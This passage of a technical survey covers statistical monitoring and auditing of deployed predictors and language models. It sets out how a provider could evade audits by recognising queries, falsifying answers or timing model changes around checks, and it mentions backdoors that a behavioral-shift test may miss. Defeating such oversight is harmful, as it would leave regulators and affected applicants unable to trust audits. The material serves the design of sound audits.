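After three refusals, Wald's number is 0.73 and the CUSUM number is 0.9. An approval then raises Wald's number to 0.80 and the CUSUM number to 1.1. On a logarithmic scale, the CUSUM chart is a running total that restarts from zero, which is why it is called a cumulative sum. Bourazas explains in lecture slides on process control that a chart based only on the current observation works well for large, abrupt shifts, but accumulating evidence detects small, persistent ones much faster.

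Because the chart keeps restarting, it will eventually raise a false alarm. Its guarantee is therefore about the average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm. In this example, a threshold of 100 gives an average run length of roughly 20,000 decisions, or nearly four years. The chance of a false alarm in any one year is still about 23%. In return, the average delay after a change is at most about 730 decisions, however late the change comes. This is below the bound of 920, which applies only to tests that limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

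### Testing by betting

Both methods so far require the auditor to name an alternative, such as 55%. Testing by betting needs only a bet that would be fair if nothing were wrong. In Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, the auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that two groups have equal approval rates. Each step uses one decision from each group, counted as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

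new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (decision in A − decision in B)]

The stake λ is the fraction of wealth at risk, and the auditor must choose it before seeing the two decisions. With a stake of 10%, an approval in A paired with a refusal in B multiplies the wealth by 1.1, the reverse multiplies it by 0.9, and two equal decisions leave it unchanged. If the groups have equal approval rates, the game is fair, so by Ville's inequality the auditor can again raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. Wald's test on group A amounts to the same game with a fixed stake of 10% on approval.

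Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that sets the stake from past results. The stake starts at zero, grows if one group keeps winning, and never exceeds half the wealth in either direction. They prove that the average time to an alarm grows at most in proportion to (1/Δ²) log(1/(Δ²α)), where Δ is the gap. The constants in the proof are far too large for planning, since they give a bound of about 508,000 pairs of applicants for a 5-point gap and α = 1%. A fixed stake of 10% would need about 1,840 pairs if the approval rates were 50% and 45%.

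The lender in the running example should not be tested for equality, because its audited gap was already 3 points. An auditor staking 10% would reach a wealth of 100 after about 9,300 pairs even if nothing had changed. Chugg and colleagues offer a version of the test that tolerates a gap of up to ε by subtracting ε from the difference in each bet. The auditor splits the initial wealth between two games, one for each direction of the gap, and raises an alarm if either game multiplies its share by 2/α. With ε at the 5-point limit, a true gap of 8 points and α = 5%, the best stake is about 6% and the alarm takes about 4,100 pairs on average. In practice it takes somewhat longer, because the algorithm has to learn the stake. A single check with 80% power needed about 4,300 applicants per group.

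Experiments on two data sets compared betting with repeated permutation tests. On credit-default data, a model's average predictions differed by 3.4 points between people with and without a university education who had the same repayment outcome. On US census data, the gap between two groups was 9 points. False alarms were measured after closing each gap artificially by raising the predictions for the lower group. Uncorrected permutation tests occasionally stopped sooner than betting, but only with false-alarm rates of about 50% or more. Correcting them by halving the significance level α after each batch made them slow. Betting's false-alarm rate stayed within α for every α between 1% and 10%, and betting was almost always the fastest method at a given false-alarm rate.

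In a third experiment, on synthetic health-insurance data, the auditor's sample over-represented some regions. Weighting the observations preserved the false-alarm guarantee but delayed the alarm.

The census experiment also included a switch from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. Every method took longer to raise an alarm, but betting was still the fastest. The theory is less reassuring, since the proof allows a delay as long as the period before the change. This is partly because the algorithm adjusts its stake in smaller and smaller steps as its history grows. If a gap opens and later closes, an alarm is not guaranteed.

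### Tracking an error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply similar mathematics to a model's risk, which is its average loss, such as its error rate. The auditor computes an upper confidence limit for the audited error rate from the audit sample. As later cases arrive, the auditor recomputes a lower limit for the current rate, using a method that stays valid however often the auditor looks. The auditor raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. Using the upper limit allows for uncertainty in the audit's estimate, which Wald's test did not account for in the example above. In one of their simulations, an audit sample of 1,000 cases put the upper limit about 2.5 points above the estimate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower limit had to exceed the estimate by about 7.5 points to raise an alarm.

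The method does not raise an alarm for harmless changes. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, it was used to check for a 10-point rise in errors after several kinds of distortion. Only moving the digit within the image consistently caused an alarm, though this was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. The experiment changed the inputs rather than the model, but the rule would respond to a worse model in the same way. Like any test of error rates, it can only be applied once the true outcomes are known.

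If conditions may vary over time, the test uses the average risk since monitoring began, which dilutes a late change. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the first 5,200 cases and 20% from then on. With a tolerance of 5 points, the running average does not cross 15% until another 5,200 cases have passed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests an average over all time steps so far, so it should have the same weakness.

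### Restarting the bets

Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any test rejects. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, turn this idea into a general method. At each step, a new bettor enters with a wealth of 1 and bets only on later observations. The auditor can track either the largest wealth among the bettors, which generalizes CUSUM, or their total wealth, which generalizes the related Shiryaev-Roberts method.

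If nothing has changed, the total wealth after n steps averages at most n, because each of the n bettors started with 1 and none can expect a profit. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 1/α, a false alarm therefore takes at least 1/α steps on average. This holds even if the observations are dependent and the distribution of outputs is unknown, as long as the bets are at best fair before the change. If the size of the change is unknown, the auditor can average over bettors with different stakes.

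Shin and colleagues note that 1/α can be a very cautious threshold for the richest bettor, as in the lending example, where a threshold of 100 gave an average run length of 20,000. Lowering it safely requires good knowledge of how the audited version behaves. Without that knowledge, they recommend using the total, which always reaches the same threshold at least as soon. If the auditor treats each week's 100 decisions as one step, a threshold of 520 guarantees an average of at least ten years between false alarms. A rise from 50% to 55% would then take about three months to detect.

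The auditor can also keep the stricter guarantee, a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, by giving later bettors less money so that all initial stakes add up to at most 1. The detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses a different restarting method to detect harmful changes in a model's loss, and its expected delay also falls as the harm grows.

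### A tolerance for language models

A language model's provider may make many small updates that an auditor is willing to accept. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, adapt betting to this case. The audited and current versions answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores, learns to tell the two versions apart. If b is the audited version's score and b′ the current version's, then

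new wealth = old wealth × [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε)

and the alarm again comes at 1/α. Dividing by exp(ε) works like a fee on every bet, so the auditor can expect to profit only if the two distributions of scores differ by more than ε. The measure of difference is the largest gap in the average of φ that any network of the permitted kind can find. Even a small tolerance adds up. With ε = 0.0038, the fees over 1,000 prompts divide the wealth by about 45.

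With ε = 0, three open models were tested after fine-tuning had removed their safety training. At α = 5%, even the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original caused an alarm within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of runs. More heavily altered versions needed fewer prompts. False-alarm rates stayed below 5% for all three models over 4,000 prompts.

The researchers based the tolerance for toxicity, ε = 0.0038, on how far Llama 3 moved when they changed only its sampling settings, such as temperature. They then fine-tuned it on five sets of unrelated tasks. The test detected all five versions in every run at low tolerances, and detected them less often as ε approached each version's estimated distance from the original. In two cases, 3 of 24 runs raised an alarm although the change was within the tolerance, which chance could explain. The version trained on tasks that included describing code and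 detecting stereotypes was the most toxic, more so than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

For translation, the tolerance was the distance produced by adding examples to the prompt. A much better translation model still caused an alarm in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

The tolerance ε is hard to interpret. In the toxicity experiments, the estimated distance for heavily altered models kept rising with more training data and had not levelled off when the data ran out. The meaning of an ε of 0.0038 therefore depends on how the auditor estimated the distance, unlike that of a 5-point limit on an approval gap. According to the paper, the test can also miss highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that a rare phrase activates.

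An outside auditor also needs the audited version's answer to each new prompt, but the provider may have withdrawn that version. Without a stored copy, the auditor has to collect the answers during the audit and cannot reuse them without losing the false-alarm guarantee. At 100 prompts a week, 10,000 recorded answers last less than two years.

### Comparing the rules

The table applies the main rules to the same change, a rise in group A's approval rate from 50% to 55%, with 100 decisions a week. It gives the average delay for each rule, measured in decisions. The row for restarted bets assumes that a new bettor starts each week and that the j-th bettor receives 1/(j(j + 1)) of the initial wealth.

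| Rule | False alarms | Delay if the change comes at the start | Delay if it comes after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly tests at 5% | In 93% of years | About 400 | About 400 |
| Weekly tests with Bonferroni | At most 5% over 52 weeks | About 6,000, longer than the year | Not covered |
| Wald's test, threshold 100 | At most 1%, ever | 920 | About 6,100 |
| Restarted bets with shrinking stakes, threshold 100 | At most 1%, ever | About 1,060 | About 2,500 |
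| CUSUM, threshold 100 | About 23% a year | About 730 | At most about 730 |

Betting with a learned stake has the same kind of guarantee as Wald's test and does not need the 55% figure. It takes more than 920 decisions because it has to learn the stake as it goes, and a late change can delay the alarm further.

CUSUM is suitable for monitoring a provider that may change its model at any time, as long as an alarm leads only to a closer look. If an alarm would lead to a penalty, the auditor could first confirm it with a single test at the 1% level on 1,000 fresh decisions. This would reduce the chance of a false accusation to about 0.3% a year and add ten weeks to the delay.

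## Theorems about a provider who wants to pass

The tests and alarm rules above compare the audited version with whatever predictor the lender uses to answer the auditor. The lender could use a different predictor for its applicants. Larger samples do not solve this problem, but several groups of researchers have worked out what an auditor would need.

### Why one interface is not enough

Regulators often audit through a dedicated interface that the provider builds and runs. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor who sees only this interface cannot detect any manipulation that keeps the answers within the limit. Their proof assumes that the provider knows the queries and the quantity the auditor will compute. For the audit to be useful, some set of answers must meet the limit, since otherwise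 every provider would fail, including honest ones. The provider can return that set and keep the answers consistent with each other, so the auditor sees what a compliant provider would have sent.

Monitoring makes this easier because the provider already has a model that passed. The lender could keep the audited version running behind the audit interface and use a new model for its applicants. Replaying the frozen inputs would produce no mismatches, and fresh applications sent through the interface would show the old gap of 3 points. A larger sample would not help, because the test results would already be correct for the audited version.

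*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) shows that an auditor can still estimate the gap between groups when the provider falsifies some of its answers, as long as the chance of corruption in each part of an answer stays below one half. But an outside auditor has no obvious way to enforce this limit.

Providers have reacted to auditors' queries in practice. According to a 2025 Reuters report cited in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), Meta tracked the terms that Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what came up. The regulators' searches then looked clean, although Meta had not introduced systematic screening.

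### A second source, even an imperfect one

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known precedent. Their software detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments and, in 2014, reported far higher emissions than in the laboratory. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had installed the software. Road measurements are less repeatable than laboratory ones, but the software did not detect that the cars were being tested.

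Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose the same remedy for predictors. The auditor compares the audit interface with a second source that the provider does not control or cannot tailor to the auditor, such as the public interface that ordinary users see. To audit a lender, for example, the auditor could collect decision letters from real applicants, submit those applicants' details to the audit interface and count how often the decisions differ.

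If the auditor could match every letter perfectly, a single disagreement would prove manipulation. In practice some applicants misremember what they entered, so even an honest lender produces disagreements. Let q be the share of disagreements with an honest lender, and γ the share of answers that the provider has changed. Then

probability of a disagreement = γ(1 − q) + (1 − γ)q

The first term covers changed answers that the auditor matched correctly, and the second covers unchanged answers that the auditor matched wrongly.

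Suppose the lender's new model has a gap of 8 points and the limit is 5. If the auditor submits 5,000 fresh applications from each group, the lender has to change 150 of group B's refusals to approvals to appear compliant, which is 1.5% of all answers. With q = 6%, an honest lender would produce an average of 30 disagreements in 500 letters, and raising an alarm at 40 or more keeps the false-alarm rate below 5%. The dishonest lender would produce about 37, so the auditor would raise an alarm only 31% of the time. Raising the power to 80% takes about 2,100 letters, compared with 107 if matching were perfect.

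Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with census data. Their predictor gave women a favourable result at only 24% of the rate for men, and the simulated provider hid this by changing women's unfavourable results in its answers to the auditor. Once it changed 32% of them, an auditor with one source concluded that the predictor met the 80% threshold. The second source did not record gender, so the auditor inferred it from first names with 94.2% accuracy. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries as cross-checks, it detected the manipulation 70% of the time, and with about 340 it did so almost always. This provider had far more to hide than the lender above, so a typical credit audit would probably need more cross-checks.

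The auditor must also estimate q from data the provider cannot influence. If the lender convinced the auditor that honest letters disagree 7.3% of the time, 37 disagreements would look normal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider who controls this estimate can always reduce the test's power to its false-alarm rate, however many cross-checks the auditor makes.

### Holding the provider to its old answers

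Other work assumes that the provider uses one model for everyone but may replace it after the audit. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, start from the fact that if the auditor can resend the old queries, a provider that wants to avoid detection can only switch to a model that repeats the recorded answers.

They call an audit manipulation-proof if this restriction is enough to fix the audited quantity. Let H be the class of models the provider might use, such as all linear models, and let S be the set of audited inputs. The audit is manipulation-proof up to ε if

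| gap(h′) − estimated gap | ≤ ε for every h′ in H that gives the recorded answers on S

For a simple class of models, this takes few queries. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone at or above some threshold on a score from 300 to 850. The auditor can find the threshold in at most ten queries by halving the range each time. Any other threshold would contradict one of the recorded answers, so the lender cannot change any decision without abandoning this kind of rule or risking a mismatch on replay.

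Random samples don't give this guarantee in general, even when they estimate the current gap accurately. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, the auditor queries a random half of a group, and the provider can later move the gap by up to 50 points by changing its answers for the other half. The auditor therefore has to choose queries that rule out as many alternative models as possible. The best deterministic strategy picks each query to minimize the number of further queries needed after the less informative answer. Yan and Zhang prove that finding this strategy is computationally intractable in general. They also give a randomized algorithm that needs more queries but is practical for models that take little compute to train.

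### Models flexible enough to fit any answers

The ten-query audit works because a threshold rule cannot treat one applicant as an exception. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study models that can. If the provider's class contains every possible way of labelling the population, the gaps consistent with the recorded answers span a range of

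2 − (share of group A that the auditor queried) − (share of group B that the auditor queried)

where the signed gap itself runs from −1 to 1. The formula depends only on how many people from each group the auditor queried. Choosing them cleverly does not narrow the range, so no strategy does better than random sampling. The same holds if the auditor doesn't know what kind of model the provider uses.

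Suppose the lender's population has 50,000 people in each group, and the auditor froze 5,000 inputs from each. The possible gaps in approval rate between the groups span a range of 2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.8, or 180 percentage points. At one extreme, the lender repeats its recorded answers for the frozen inputs, approves everyone else in group A and refuses everyone else in group B. It would then approve 95% of group A and 4.7% of group B, and replaying the frozen inputs would still find no mismatch.

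If the auditor is concerned only about a rise in the gap, the choice of inputs matters a little. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, count the decisions a provider could reverse to widen the gap, namely refusals in the favoured group and approvals in the other. If there are N of these and the auditor can freeze B inputs, the possible rise is at least

(N − B) / size of the larger group

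Here N is 25,000 + 23,500 = 48,500. Even if the auditor used all 10,000 inputs on such decisions, the gap could rise by 77 points, compared with 87 for the random sample. Ruling out any rise would take 48,500 frozen inputs, nearly half the population.

No lender would want a model this extreme. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with logistic regression and small neural networks, the changes that remained possible were smaller than the theoretical bounds, but a larger audit didn't eliminate them. Godinot and colleagues tried about 500 configurations of linear models, simple neural networks and decision trees on three datasets, and found that the room for manipulation varied widely. On the two larger datasets, the configurations that predicted best allowed little manipulation. The most flexible ones often allowed almost the full range, and choosing them usually lowered accuracy by less than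 one percentage point. A provider who planned to evade the audit could therefore choose a flexible model and lose little accuracy.

These results are a reason not to rely on replay alone for monitoring. They concern what old answers guarantee about a later model. If the lender answered honestly, a property test on fresh applicants would detect a 77-point jump almost immediately with any kind of model.

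### What prior knowledge adds

An auditor who knows roughly how an honest predictor should behave might notice answers that look wrong. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes this knowledge as a set of models that the auditor would find plausible. The researchers prove that this knowledge gives no protection if the provider knows the set, because the provider can choose answers that are both plausible and fair. Answers recorded at an earlier audit have the same problem, because the provider has already seen them.

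One proposal is for the auditor to privately collect cases with known correct answers, such as past loans with their repayment records. The auditor then sets the highest error rate it would believe of an honest provider and treats anything higher as suspicious. This can work because changing answers to close a gap usually makes them less accurate, but it can miss small changes. If a lender's honest error rate is 15% and the auditor accepts up to 18%, the lender can change 1.5% of its answers and still pass this check, because its error rate rises to at most 16.5%.

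In the experiments, models predicted employment from census records or attributes of celebrities from photographs. A provider could hide a gap of 10 to 20 points, depending on the task and the auditor's threshold. As the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 cases, the amount a provider could hide fell to zero for recognising smiles, where honest models all reach similar accuracy. In the other three settings, the provider could still hide some of the gap. Loan default is hard to predict, so a lender could probably hide some of its gap too. The method also fails if the correct answers show no gap between the groups, because fair answers are then never suspicious.

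### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

The oblivious protocol that Godinot and colleagues published in August 2026 prevents the provider from learning which inputs the auditor is testing. It uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry. The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate inputs.
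2. The provider records an answer for every candidate and sends the auditor a digest, a short cryptographic summary that lets the auditor detect any later change to the answers.
3. The auditor picks a random sample of candidates and retrieves only their answers. The sample also includes some canaries, inputs whose true answers the auditor already has from another source, such as the provider's ordinary service.
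4. The auditor computes the gap from the sample and checks the canaries. A false answer to a canary exposes the provider.

The provider has to falsify answers across the whole candidate set, and because it can't predict the sample, it needs a safety margin. Let n and N be the sizes of the smaller group in the sample and in the candidate set. Godinot and colleagues prove that a provider can pass with probability 1 − δ by falsifying

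(true gap − limit + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

answers. They call this a lower bound on the provider's effort, but the proof shows only that this many false answers are enough. A provider may get by with fewer.

If the provider falsifies a share s of the answers and cannot recognise the canaries, k canaries expose it with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k. The table applies this formula to the lender with a true gap of 8 points, assuming 100,000 candidates, a sample of 10,000, equal groups and 50 canaries.

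| What the lender does | False answers | Chance that a canary exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the 10,000 sampled inputs and falsifies just enough answers | 1.5% | 53% |
| Does not know the sample and keeps the smallest margin that gives a 95% chance of passing | 2.3% | 68% |
| Does not know the sample and follows the formula with δ = 5% | 3.6% | 84% |
| Answers every candidate with the stored audited version | At least 2.5% | At least 72% |

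The second row uses a normal approximation to the sampling error instead of the more cautious formula. Hiding the sample helps, but less than the formula suggests. Hiding the sample makes no difference in the last row, because a lender who kept the audited version can give that version's answers without knowing which ones the auditor will read. Such a lender has about a 98% chance of passing the fairness test. In that case the auditor depends entirely on the canaries, whose true answers have to come from a second source. The protocol therefore makes a second source more useful, but the auditor still needs one.

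The paper's experiments give similar results. They used models trained on credit-card defaults, criminal recidivism and hate speech, and measured what it would take to hide half of each model's gap. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rose from 20% under the ordinary audit to 36% under the oblivious protocol for gender in the credit data, and from 68% to 90% for race in the recidivism data. The near-doubling of detection in many settings should be read with care, because in all seven settings the number of false answers under the oblivious protocol matches what it would take to erase the whole gap, while the ordinary audit required the provider to hide only half. A provider that accepted a smaller safety margin would be harder to catch.

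Manipulation is much harder to detect when one group is small. In the hate-speech data, the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates, so a few false answers were enough to change its rate. Fifty canaries detected the manipulation only 2.8% of the time, up from 1.5%. Godinot and colleagues recommend sampling the groups separately to avoid a severe imbalance.

The provider must be willing, or compelled by a regulator, to agree on the candidates, answer all of them and run the retrieval software, but it does not need to change its model or reveal its parameters. The protocol requires little computation. After some preparation, a query to a database with room for about a million yes-or-no decisions took roughly a millisecond. The candidates must represent the people the lender serves, since passing on an unrepresentative set shows little about anyone else. Cryptographic proofs about the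 model itself, discussed later, are a separate approach that requires more of the provider.

### Updates that keep the audited property

Requiring a provider's model to keep giving its old answers can block useful updates as well as harmful ones, so Ajarra and Basu allow any update that keeps the audited gap. The provider tells the auditor what class of models it intends to use next, such as random forests, and the auditor searches that class for models whose gap is close to that of the audited version. Ajarra and Basu call the set of all such models the prospect class. If the tolerance is 1 point, the audited gap is 3 points, and at least one model in the new class has a gap of exactly 3, the prospect class contains every model in the new class with a gap between 2 and 4 points.

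A weak audit has to find one suitable model and estimate its gap, while a strong audit has to identify exactly which models belong to the prospect class. Ajarra and Basu prove that both audits are possible for any finite class of models, but the auditor may need a lot of data because the estimates must be accurate for every model at once. For a weak audit of a million models, with a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, their bound is about 136,000 labelled cases, ignoring constant factors.

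For infinite classes, the difficulty depends on how many different patterns of treatment the models can produce. The standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a class of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can label three suitably placed points in all eight ways. Ajarra and Basu's SP dimension (SP for statistical parity) counts labellings as different only if they give different gaps between the groups' approval rates. If two of the points are men and one is a woman, approving nobody and approving everybody both give a gap of zero, and approving either man alone gives the same gap as approving the other. The eight labellings produce only five different signed gaps, so the SP dimension is log₂ 5, or about 2.3.

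A weak audit of a class is possible exactly when the class's SP dimension is finite. The number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension and to 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance. The SP dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, so auditing the gap should take no more data than learning the model, up to constant factors. Neither kind of audit is possible for classes with infinite VC dimension. Strong audits of infinite classes are difficult even when the VC dimension is finite, so Ajarra and Basu instead sample models from the class to estimate what share of it is suitable. They tested this on a logistic regression whose owner planned to move to a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on recidivism data and 0.8 points on student data.

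These guarantees assume that the provider discloses the update and that the labelled cases contain the model's real answers. They do not cover a lender who announces random forests and deploys something else. Even if the announcement is honest, the auditor has to check which model in the announced class the lender chose. The theory is most useful for deciding which disclosed updates a regulator could allow without a completely new audit.

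### What must be true for monitoring to work

An auditor who wants to catch a provider determined to pass depends on five assumptions.

1. The provider cannot distinguish the auditor's queries from ordinary use. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show the need for this in their proof about a single interface. If the provider recognises the queries, it can answer them with the audited version, and both identity tests and property tests will pass. Hiding the sample inside a known candidate set meets this assumption only partly, since the provider still knows that every candidate is part of an audit.

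2. Everyone gets the same model. Yan and Zhang rely on this when they treat recorded answers as restrictions on the model in use. If a lender uses one model for online applications and another in its branches, an auditor who applies online could reconstruct the online model perfectly and still learn nothing about the branches. The auditor then has to sample from every channel.

3. The provider cannot predict when checks will happen. None of the theorems above deals with timing directly, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that regulators currently have to announce audits in advance. Even perfectly disguised queries find nothing wrong if the lender restores the audited version for everyone on the announced day. Simulations of known and hidden timetables, discussed below, examine how much secrecy helps.

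4. The auditor has a reference that the provider has not influenced. Two results support this: the proof about a provider who controls the estimate of matching errors, and the proof about prior knowledge that the provider shares. Without an independent reference, the provider can adjust its answers to whatever the auditor expects. Decision letters from applicants, private repayment records and canaries can all serve this purpose, as long as the provider has not supplied or selected them.

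5. The auditor knows how much an honest provider's answers vary. In the formula for disagreements, this is q. If the true rate is 6% but the auditor assumes 4%, a check of 500 letters will falsely accuse an honest lender more than half the time. If the auditor assumes too high a rate, real manipulation looks like noise. For language models the honest range can be wide, so the list of permitted configurations that Lu and colleagues propose is especially useful there. The auditor should still measure the variation among those configurations independently.

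## Fixed, random and escalating schedules in calculation and simulation

How long a changed predictor stays in use depends on how often the auditor checks and how likely each check is to find the change. Suppose the auditor checks every k days with power p, and the change comes at a random moment between two checks. The next check is then k/2 days away on average. Each time a check misses the change, the auditor waits another k days, and the average number of misses before a detection is (1 − p)/p. Therefore

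average detection delay = k/2 + k(1 − p)/p

### The lender on ten replayed inputs a day

Suppose the lender's auditor can replay an average of ten frozen inputs a day and may save them up for larger checks. If an update changes 1% of decisions, the replay formula gives a power of 95% for a monthly check of 300 inputs, 51% for a weekly check of 70 and just under 10% for a daily check of 10. The monthly check has an average delay of 15 + 30 × 0.049/0.951, or about 16.5 days. The table gives the delay in days for this and other sizes of change.

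| Share of decisions changed | Monthly, 300 inputs | Weekly, 70 inputs | Daily, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.0 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.1% | 101 | 100 | 100 |

Weekly checks detect a 1% change six days sooner than monthly checks, but daily checks detect it less than half a day sooner than weekly ones. The auditor needs about 100 inputs on average to hit a changed decision, which takes about ten days at ten inputs a day, whatever the schedule. More frequent checks reduce only the time that inputs wait for the next check. For a 5% change, nearly all of the delay under monthly checks is this waiting time, so frequent checks help a lot. For a 0.1% change they hardly help, and the auditor needs more inputs or better-chosen ones.

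These figures assume that every check draws different frozen inputs. If the auditor sent the same ten every day, a deterministic predictor would return the same answers each time, so a change that didn't affect those answers on the first day would never be detected. A 1% change has a 90% chance of going undetected this way. The auditor's file of 10,000 inputs lasts 1,000 days at ten a day, after which the auditor can shuffle it and start again.

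Splitting a noisy test into small checks reduces its power, whereas a replay can be split without this loss because a single mismatch proves a change, however few inputs the auditor sent that day. Suppose the auditor can submit 300 fresh applications from each group each month and wants to detect a rise in the approval gap from 3 points to 8. One batch of 1,800 per group every six months has 86% power and an average delay of four months. If the auditor instead tests 300 per group every month and divides the same 5% false-alarm allowance among the six checks, each check has only 8% power, because a 5-point rise rarely stands out from chance in a batch that small, and the average delay is twelve months. Rules that carry evidence forward from one check to the next, such as CUSUM, avoid much of this loss.

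### When the provider chooses the moment

A provider that knows the timetable can change its model right after a check. The first wait is then k days instead of k/2, and the average delay rises to k/p. For a 1% change, that is 31.5 days with monthly checks but only 10.5 with daily ones. When checks are small and frequent, a provider therefore gains little from timing the change this way if it leaves the new model in place.

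The theory of inspection games covers the general problem, in which an inspector with few inspections faces a party that plans around them. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the theory to arms control studies in the 1960s. Much of it concerns nuclear plants, where the inspector wants to quickly detect any diversion of material by the operator.

*On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) solves a version small enough to work through by hand. In the lender's case, a full audit at the end of each quarter always exposes any change. The auditor can also make one extra check, after either the first month or the second. The lender wants to keep a new model in use for as long as possible, and a change made at the moment of a check escapes that check. The table shows how many months the new model stays in use.

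| When the lender changes its model | Check after month 1 | Check after month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the quarter | 1 | 2 |
| After month 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After month 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the lender knows the check comes after month 1, it waits until the check is over and then uses the changed model for two months. If it knows the check comes after month 2, it changes the model at once and again gets two months. But if the auditor tosses a coin to choose the date and keeps the result secret, the lender gets one month or two with equal probability, an average of 1.5, whether it changes the model at once or waits until after month 1. The auditor cannot lower this average, because the lender can also toss a coin to choose between those two starting times and average 1.5 months whichever date the auditor picks.

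Secrecy has a similar advantage over longer timespans. In a year of thirteen four-week periods with one extra check, the lender has 28 weeks before a change is detected if the check is on the best date known in advance, and about 20 weeks under Krieger's solution for a secret date.

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) lets the inspector make any number of checks at any time of the year. If the provider times a change to maximize the average delay before detection, that delay is 37%, 21% or 15% of the year with one, two or three secret checks. With evenly spaced checks that the provider can observe, it is 50%, 33% or 25%. For eleven checks and a year-end audit, the formulas give about 16 days if the checks are secret and 30 if the provider can observe them. Sixteen days is close to the average for a change made at a random time, so secrecy removes nearly all the advantage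 of choosing when to make the change.

All these figures assume that a check never misses a change. With 50% power, a single secret check allows a change to go undetected for an average of 61% of the year, compared with 67% for the best observable check in Avenhaus (2004), *Applications of Inspection Games*. Hiding the date of a check therefore reduces this time much less when the check is weak than when it never misses.

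### Hiding the dates is not enough

H. Diamond published the optimal secret timetable in 1982. For two checks a year, the auditor draws only one random number, which fixes both dates. The first check always falls within the first 153 days, and the second between day 153 and day 287. A draw in the middle of the range puts them on days 79 and 236. With many checks, the timetable is close to a regular one with a secret starting day.

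A provider that notices one of these checks can work out when the next is due. Avenhaus and Krieger find that if the provider can observe the checks, the auditor can do no better than even spacing, so keeping the timetable secret no longer helps. Independent random dates are harder to predict but leave longer gaps. The table gives the average delay in days for three ways of checking about once a month, if the provider times its change as well as it can with what it knows. It again assumes that a check never misses a change.

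| How the auditor picks the day | Provider cannot recognise checks | Provider recognises each check |
|---|---|---|
| The same secret day every month | 15 | 30 |
| A new random day within each month | 19 | Up to 45 |
| A 1-in-30 chance every day | 30 | 30 |

The figure of 45 days arises when a check falls on the first day of a month. The provider then knows that the next check will come in the following month, on average in the middle. A daily lottery keeps the provider from predicting the next check, but its gaps are so uneven that the average wait is 30 days for every provider, including one that changed its model by accident. An auditor that can disguise its queries as ordinary applications should prefer a regular timetable with a secret start. If the provider can recognise the queries, neither kind of randomness helps the auditor here, as long as a changed model stays in place.

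### A provider that switches back

A lender could also restore the audited version whenever it expects a check. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses a game that fits this case, because the inspector catches a violation only by inspecting in the period when it happens. The inspector has m inspections for n periods, and the other side can count how many it has used. Let b be the penalty for being caught, as a multiple of the gain from one successful violation. The inspector should inspect in the current period with probability

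s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) × b^(m − i)

The sum runs over i from 0 to m, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n.

With four checks over twelve months and a penalty equal to the gain, the auditor should check in the first month with probability 29% (232/794). The probability for the second month falls to 24% if the auditor checked in the first, and rises to 31% if not. A lender that plans to use a forbidden model for one month can expect 42% of the gain it would have made without checks. A penalty of ten times the gain cuts this to about 1%. A lender that knew the four dates in advance would keep the full gain.

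Von Stengel also studies an inspector that publicly commits to these probabilities. Under suitable payoffs, the inspected party then obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. Nothing deters it after that, so an auditor should avoid using up its checks early where the provider can see.

An auditor can thus gain from publishing its rule while hiding the dates. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove a compatible result in *Governing AI Forgetting*, which studies audits of whether a company has removed the influence of deleted personal data from its model. Such audits are more cost-effective when the auditor discloses how intensively it will inspect, because disclosure commits the auditor. Their analysis doesn't cover the choice of dates.

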